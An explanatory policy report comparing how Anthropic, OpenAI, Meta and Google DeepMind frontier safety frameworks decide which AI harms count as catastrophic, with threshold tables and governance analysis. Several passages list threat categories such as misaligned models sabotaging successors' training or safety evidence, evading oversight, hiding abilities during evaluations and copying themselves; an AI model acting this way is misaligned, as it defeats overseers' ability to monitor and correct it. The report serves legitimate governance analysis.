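# Who decides which harms count as catastrophic in frontier safety frameworks

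## What a frontier safety framework is and how a harm gets into one

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it does when a model reaches a set level of ability. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers also have everyday rules that cover a much wider range of problems. A framework adds stricter rules for a few harms that the developer treats as catastrophic, most often attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

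If tests show that a model could cause a harm on that short list, the developer may have to delay the model's release or stop training it. Only the everyday rules cover harms that aren't listed. Companies, governments and civil-society groups have all drawn up such lists, and they disagree about what belongs on them.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed within months.

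On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), each company undertakes to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without countermeasures, and to explain how it chose them. If it cannot keep a risk below its threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model.

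The Seoul commitments obliged companies to have a list of harms but left its contents to them, and put no figure on "severe". Companies were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", civil society, academics and the public took part. At the close of the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Almost two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that there was still no established way to validate, before a release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept.

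Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had not, including Zhipu and the French company Mistral. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

At first, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI that scored all twelve frameworks, identifies two laws that changed this. Developers that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must give their framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one, and they face a fine of up to $1 million each time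 they violate it. Lawmakers in both places defined the broad class of harm, but companies still write much of the detail in the rules that governments enforce against them.

### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

A developer that fears its model could help someone start a deadly epidemic needs a threat model before its engineers have anything to test. A threat model is a specific account of who would cause the harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says some analysts start from a disaster and look for ways AI could enable it, while others start from what models can do and look for ways to misuse those capabilities. One of Meta's threat models for biological weapons concerns small groups with low or moderate skill who learn to carry out complex laboratory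 procedures reliably.

The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model, which is the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. If the developer is worried about an unskilled attacker, the threshold is the point where the model makes up for the attacker's missing skill. OpenAI's 2025 framework set it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with only basic technical training to create known biological or chemical threats.

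The developer then tests the model. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well novices do on relevant tasks with and without the model. According to METR, Anthropic ran such trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, checked whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. If the results reach the threshold, the developer adds safeguards by tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), filtering what the model will answer, and monitoring its users. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. During 2025, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

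Each step in this chain narrows the original fear, from an epidemic to whether a science graduate does better at laboratory tasks with a chatbot than without one. An attack by trained virologists and an accident in a legitimate laboratory each need a separate threat model, and without one, nobody tests for them. Stelling and colleagues found concrete threat scenarios in only two of the twelve frameworks, Meta's and that of xAI, the maker of Grok, so outsiders can seldom check how a harm was narrowed. Most developers also leave words like "meaningful" undefined, so the people who read the test results decide what the threshold was.

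### Five choices inside every list

The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: AI must add to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible pathway to it, and it must happen at once or be potentially irreversible. These are inclusion tests, conditions a harm has to meet before a framework covers it. Evidence bears on them, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is enough, which routes to it count, what baseline to compare it with, whose actions to worry about, and who has the power to change these answers. The following sections examine each company policy, law and public list through these five choices.

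The amount of harm is the easiest of them to see, because some developers give numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion. An attack on a power grid that killed 300 people and cost $5 billion would therefore exceed xAI's threshold but fall well below OpenAI's. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that Anthropic's first policy offered no rigorous justification for its figures, and that picking them is an exercise of power over how society values human life. A company also has a motive to argue for a high number, since that puts its own models in a lower risk class. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that documented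 how it had set its tolerance for risk, and almost none that had sought outside guidance on it. Critics can at least dispute an unexplained number. They have much less to work with in Google DeepMind's framework, which referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

Frameworks are more likely to include a harm that a model causes quickly and directly than an equally large one that develops slowly or through many steps. Anthropic's first definition covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh pointed out that several models, each below the threshold, might together do what none could do alone, and that AI-driven misinformation might erode trust in democratic institutions over years. The second is a diffuse harm, made up of many small or separate injuries that are large only in total. The industry argues that sudden, irreversible harms leave no time to react and so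 need precautions in advance. That is a good reason to treat fast harms specially, but it does not show that slow ones are smaller or that anyone will correct them in time.

Frameworks also need a baseline, because developers generally want to count only net-new risk, the harm that AI makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI's biological threshold used a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's used a world without generative AI. Several developers instead compare their models, at least in part, with what competitors have already released, so their baseline moves as new models come out. If each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by a tenth over the best model already on the market, each increase looks small, but after seven releases the chance has nearly doubled. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges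 this problem, which it calls "risk creep", but also gives the opposing argument that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while less careful ones press on. If an equally able model is already on sale, withholding another may protect nobody. But the public is exposed to the total risk, and a moving baseline leaves no developer responsible for it.

Whether a framework covers a harm also depends on who causes it. Aviation safety engineers mostly worry about unintended failures, whereas AI frameworks give more weight to deliberate misuse by outsiders. Some also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, though Meta's did not when METR compared the twelve policies in December 2025. No entry in METR's comparison of covered threats singled out the developer or its home government as the source of harm. Foreign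 or unnamed states did appear as possible attackers. For example, an upper threshold in Anthropic's policy at that time concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But a state can also use AI against its own population, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts unlawful surveillance among the prominent risks that frameworks emphasise less.

All of these answers can change, usually at the developer's discretion. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, even though companies had promised under the Seoul commitments to give public reasons when their approach changes. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability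 thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and in August it published a final version that left out the draft's capability thresholds. The harder question is contestability, meaning whether people outside the deciding body can see its reasons, object, and get an answer that can change the decision. Most of the twelve developers did not explain why they had left out particular risks, which makes it hard even to begin an objection.

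### "Catastrophic" outside AI

Governments had to settle similar choices for floods, epidemics and terrorism. The American emergency agency FEMA does it in words, defining a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". Britain uses numbers. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, grades the impact of each risk from 1 to 5, and "catastrophic" is the label for level 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these indicators:

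| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The current edition of the UK's National Risk Register, dated 14 July 2026, still has a "moderate" band that runs up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported.

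Deaths and money fall under only two of the seven dimensions that officials score. The others include essential services, the environment and public behaviour, so a risk can reach level 5 without a huge death toll. In 2026 officials moved the failure of water infrastructure up to "catastrophic" after further analysis of how it would affect essential services, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They grade likelihood separately, giving a pandemic the top impact score and a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years. Some AI developers, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere, also consider likelihood, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Without a probability, a severity threshold doesn't specify whether a one-in-ten chance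 of a thousand deaths is acceptable, or only a one-in-a-million chance.

British officials also have written criteria for leaving a risk out of their assessment. An assessment document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) lists three: the impact would not be enough to challenge central government, the chance of the worst plausible case is below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years, or the impact is too similar to that of a risk already included. Excluded risks go onto a list for later review. Government departments assess the risks, and experts from industry, charities and universities challenge their assessments. The full version of the assessment is secret.

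The register, however, covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. Officials class artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, one that wears down the economy, security or way of life over years, and they assess chronic risks by a separate method that does not use the five-point scale. Under the British system, a harm from AI can therefore be labelled "catastrophic" only if it comes about through a sudden emergency, such as a national power outage.

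## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The latest of its nine versions, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers did not intend), and AI that automates research.

The first version of the policy counted large-scale devastation as catastrophic, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Kasirzadeh found these figures unjustified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such figures. It defines "catastrophic risk" as "risks of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI" and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic adds that it uses the term in its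 plain meaning and addresses laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's Senate Bill 53, in separate documents. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have been large enough for the first definition, but under the current one Anthropic would have to judge whether it was severe enough.

### Harms added, dropped and reworded

In 2023 Anthropic's main concerns were models that could help people make dangerous weapons and models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, in version 2.0, it reduced self-copying to a checkpoint that led to more testing but no automatic safeguards, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first had in mind called for them. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The list has changed a good deal since then:

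| Harm | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Same, if the weapons could cause catastrophic damage | Unchanged |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Substantial help to state weapons programmes | Significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 | AI that can replace rare experts, for weapons as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
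| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Same thresholds as chemical and biological | No threshold | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, no threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Part of the AI research threshold | Own threshold | Own threshold, renamed |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold | One threshold, with two ways to meet it |

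Neither the changelog nor the announcement of version 3.0 gives a reason for leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons. The closest explanation is a general remark that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is harder to follow. In 2025 the company said it would keep assessing them so that a future version of the policy could set a threshold, but version 3.0 did not set one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, called the continued omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, doesn't seem to regard them as a lesser concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he named cyberattacks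 alongside biological weapons as misuses that developers' safeguards have to prevent.

Sabotage, by contrast, gained its own threshold. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached this level. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy updates, concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it added the sabotage threshold, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, for example, corrupt the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety, and so make a later global catastrophe irreversibly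 more likely.

This sabotage would cause harm indirectly. It might kill nobody itself, and the disaster might come years later through other systems. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered only devastation that a model caused directly, so this harm would have been hard to fit under it. Now that Anthropic has accepted one slow, indirect route to catastrophe, it can't easily exclude the gradual erosion of democratic institutions just for being slow and indirect. It would need another reason, such as the difficulty of measuring that erosion.

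### How Anthropic says it chose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) attributes the choice of harms to studies that the company paid for, talks with subject experts and forecasters, published research, exchanges with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and debate among its own staff. The passage names none of the experts and mentions no government, civil-society group or member of the public, although the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic said the policy helped to satisfy, include explaining what part such groups played. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic thanked unnamed "external groups" for guidance and gave an email address for suggestions, inviting them from organisations that evaluate frontier AI risks or work on safety and security standards.

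Anthropic's comments on individual harms come closer to an inclusion test than these inputs do. It set a threshold for weapons of mass destruction because AI could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. It held back from setting one for cyberattacks, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. It left persuasive AI out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not well enough understood. So a harm was more likely to be included if AI helped attackers more than defenders, and if researchers already knew how to describe it. The second condition favours subjects that AI safety researchers already study.

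Since February 2026 Anthropic has had to state its criteria for choosing threat models in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The August 2026 edition used four threat models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the policy since February, none of which adds a harm. They concern the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and governance.

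### The February 2026 rewrite

Until version 3.0, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

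In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need were also more than any single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

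Developers face a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Critics objected that a promise that lapses when competitors ignore it is worth much less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, saw some value in a company being honest about what it cannot do alone, but raised the concern that other developers would take the rewrite as a cue to weaken their own commitments. It also noted the new system's heavy reliance on Anthropic's reports about itself. An employee who led the rewrite anticipated the complaint in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other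 developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model past the AI research threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic also decides whether it still has that lead. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it may pause in other circumstances too.

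The collective action argument is serious when applied to pauses, because what a developer loses by pausing depends on what its competitors do. But it has little bearing on which harms the policy covers. Anthropic could set a threshold for cyberattacks, test its models against it and publish the results regardless of what anyone else does.

### The novel-weapons threshold, before and after May 2026

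The February wording covered AI systems that could "significantly help threat actors" (for example, teams with moderate resources and expert support) make and use chemical or biological weapons. The potential damages had to be "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

Anthropic changed both parts of this in version 3.3, on 26 May. The threshold now covers systems that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The company gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team go all the way from designing an agent to releasing it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is fixed as a world with only the best AI models of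 2023. The weapon need only have the potential to do about as much harm as COVID-19.

Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". It called the change a clarification in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

The May wording is broader than the February wording on severity, because a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 now counts, but narrower on the kind of help that counts. Suppose a model halves the time that an established weapons team needs to develop an unprecedented pathogen. That is significant help, so the model would have met the February threshold. If the team already employs the specialists it needs, the model does not replace any experts and arguably falls short of the May threshold. Mowshowitz similarly objected that looking only at substitution for experts excludes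 other ways a model could help. A year earlier, version 2.2 had explicitly counted "substantially accelerating existing processes".

In August, Anthropic did not go so far as to say that its models could replace the scarce experts, Webull reported. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the same models would have met the old threshold. If a model does meet the new one, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous content, to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It only recommends that the industry adopt the much stronger security that the threshold might require. The threshold's wording therefore affects which requests Anthropic blocks and what it tells the public more than it affects whether Anthropic releases a model.

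### Who decides and who checks

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a revised threshold until it is in force.

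The same two people approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust, whose explicit approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The policy still gives it no veto over which harms are on the list. Its independence also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's stock-market filing as showing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

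Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic has also commissioned some reviews voluntarily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For a full review, the policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic and lets them publish anything except confidential information.

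Reviewers comment on the Risk Report's information, reasoning and redactions. They could complain that a harm is missing, but Anthropic doesn't have to ask them whether one is. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, but leaving a harm off the list doesn't breach the policy. Version 3.4 has no procedure for people outside the company to propose a harm and get an answer.

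### The AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any other. A model meets the current version if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one year. If more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective in a normal year, they would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in a doubled year.

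In July Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools are speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it down, so that overall progress is steady or falling. It explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its stock-market filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that it believed this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that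 both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

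Acting on a forecast makes sense for this harm because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time that progress appears in test results. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models, on the grounds that confidential details could help other developers speed up. The filing doesn't identify the models or give the acceleration the company expects.

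It is unclear whether the determination makes outside review compulsory. Review is required only if the trust requests it or a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold, and Anthropic has not yet named the models its determination covers. The company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

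## OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind: tests for inclusion and the case of persuasion

Anthropic explains its choices harm by harm, while OpenAI and Meta publish general tests that a harm must pass to get on their lists. Publishing tests should make a list easier to dispute, since an outsider can argue that a missing harm passes them. But the two companies drew different lists from nearly identical tests. Google DeepMind publishes no such tests. In September 2025 it added the use of AI to manipulate what people believe and do, a harm that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

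### The tests

Meta published its tests first, on 3 February 2025. OpenAI followed ten weeks later with version 2 of its framework, and acknowledged in a footnote that Meta's tests had influenced its own. By June, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gave much the same features as the reason for singling out some risks. The table compares the conditions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with those that Meta (2025) set:

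| Test | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | There is a causal path, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm | No separate test |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects, with no figures |
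| Net new | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with older tools, such as those of 2021 | Impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with existing tools |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it | Same |

A harm has to pass every test, but it fails the last one only if it is both slow and reparable. Ransomware that shuts down hospitals passes because it does damage at once, even though engineers can restore the computers. An engineered virus might take months to kill most of its victims, but it also passes because nobody can recall it.

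OpenAI also requires that a risk be measurable, which depends on the state of research rather than on the harm. There is a practical case for this requirement, since a company can't tie a safeguard to a test result if nobody knows how to write the test. But being unable to measure a danger doesn't make it less serious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named things that might go wrong.

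OpenAI partly answers this objection with a second list, called Research Categories, of capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet pass the tests for inclusion. OpenAI promises to work on threat models and measurements for them. Four of the five categories concern models that carry out long attacks without human direction, hide their abilities during evaluations, copy themselves and survive on their own, or undermine their safeguards. The fifth is help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

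OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its definition counts only casualties and financial losses. A stolen election would qualify only if someone could trace thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses to it. Meta's wording could cover political harm more easily, but it gives no figures, so it leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply it.

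Both companies count only net-new risk, so what they count depends on the baseline. Meta's original baseline of existing tools could include AI models already on the market, which allowed "risk creep" as the baseline moved. In April 2026 Meta changed the baseline to a world without general-purpose AI. But it still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Such a study could find little uplift from a model even if it adds a lot of danger compared with a world without AI.

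### Different lists from similar tests

In 2025 both companies listed cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also tracked AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors. A model reaches OpenAI's upper threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

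Meta left self-improvement out of its 2025 framework without explaining why. It said only, in general terms, that it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes and not on "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present.

OpenAI called self-improvement a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". It feared a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and whose harms would be hard to predict. OpenAI's causal path is missing its last step, because any deaths would come not from faster research itself but later, through abilities that nobody can yet describe. "Potentially irremediable" is also weaker than what the test requires. A strict reader could therefore apply the same tests and exclude self-improvement. Leaving it off because of these gaps would be a mistake, since it may still be one of the most dangerous things on the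 list.

In April 2026, Meta added loss of control to its framework in version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. One of the scenarios is AI development that moves faster than the company can evaluate it. The four tests are the same as before apart from the new baseline, but Meta applies them differently to loss of control. For weapons and cyberattacks, it names a catastrophe and works out how AI could cause it. For loss of control, it names two safeguards that could fail, its ability to evaluate models before deployment and to monitor them afterwards. It then assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" if an AI system stopped performing as intended, and accepts that people may not be able to foresee what the harm would be or when it would happen.

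This is a reasonable way to treat loss of control. A developer that can no longer monitor its models has lost the means to fix what goes wrong, so the harm is irremediable even if it arrives slowly. But Meta also states in the same document that catastrophic harms that "unfold gradually" may fail its tests, and it leaves those to other company processes. The argument it accepts for loss of control could also apply to some of these harms. People also use elections and a free press to notice and correct mistakes, and a society that gradually loses these institutions may not be able to restore them.

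Meta also includes at least one diffuse harm. Under cybersecurity it lists scams on a scale that AI would make possible, with software that picks victims, wins their trust over long conversations and launders the money through tens of thousands of fake accounts. Each victim may lose only a modest sum. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not list scams separately. Meta's experience with scammers on its own platforms, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, may have influenced the choice.

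The companies also disagree about nuclear weapons, though they describe similar obstacles. OpenAI tracked them until 2025, when it moved them to its research list. It reasoned that fissile material is hard to get, that much of the necessary expertise is secret, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Meta also says materials are hard to get, and calls nuclear risk an emerging area. Google DeepMind covers nuclear and radiological weapons under the same threshold as chemical and biological ones.

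These are the three lists in force in December 2026, including the 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

| Harm | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Research only | Yes |
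| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass scams | Not listed | Yes, under cybersecurity | Not listed separately |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes, under loss of control | Yes |
| Models that evade oversight | Research only | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, at a lower threshold |
| AI-run machinery, such as drone swarms | Not listed | Research only | Not listed |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Dropped in 2025 | Not listed | Yes, as "exploratory" |

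### What settled the lists

OpenAI applies its tests through what it calls a "holistic" assessment, and when it finds that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to track it. The assessment draws on the company's own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the American government and its partners. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises on safeguards, though the company's top leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions.

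In practice, the companies seem to give a lot of weight to how far research on a harm has come. OpenAI kept self-copying models off its main list because threat models for this risk were "not yet sufficiently mature". Meta chose the parts of loss of control where it had more mature and measurable threat models. Google DeepMind covers the areas where "early research" led it to think severe risks were most likely.

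This is a sensible way to decide what to test in the short term. But a threat model matures only if someone pays people to work on it, and the companies decide where much of that money goes. A company that employs virologists and security engineers but few political scientists will probably have better threat models for pandemics and hacking than for the decline of democratic institutions, regardless of which danger is greater.

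As part of their study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how well developers identify risks. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and scored every company on each one, giving supporting quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

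The study's section on risk identification examined how developers classify known risks, search for unknown ones and model how risks lead to harm. The median score was 16%. A company that matched the best of the twelve developers' scores on every criterion would have reached 47%. Most developers scored near zero on searching for unknown risks, because they focused on categories they had chosen in advance. Most also failed to justify leaving out known risks.

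A company with a low score may still have chosen the right harms. The researchers gave credit for written commitments, not for how well a company carried them out, and they acknowledged that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their standard comes from industries that had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that knows why it left out a harm could give its reasons in a paragraph, without waiting for better science. The gap between the median and the best scores also suggests many developers could improve by copying practices that other companies already follow.

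### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI (2023) introduced its first framework on 18 December 2023 to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks, and persuasion was one of the categories. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

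OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that it would deal with them by other means. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the subject.

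Among OpenAI's other policies, the ban on political campaigning lets the company act against users it catches, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the next model is. OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasion, but under the framework no finding from that work would automatically delay a release.

The argument about society-wide solutions has some force, because campaigners can use many different models, or none, so one company can't protect an election by withholding its own. But the same is true of cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks those and also promises to contribute to better cyberdefence policies and tools, so it evidently thinks a framework can cover a problem for society as a whole.

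OpenAI didn't specify which tests persuasion had failed. Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he had already criticised when Meta proposed it. OpenAI's wording suggests another explanation, because the sentence that rejects persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm, which covers only casualties and economic damage.

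Neither explanation rules out the worst cases. A false rumour may be easy to correct, but a government that wins an election through manipulation could change the electoral rules to stay in power. Propaganda can also contribute to mass killing, which would meet OpenAI's severity threshold. OpenAI might fairly object that the path from a persuasive model to such an outcome is too uncertain, but the path from self-improvement to severe harm is uncertain too.

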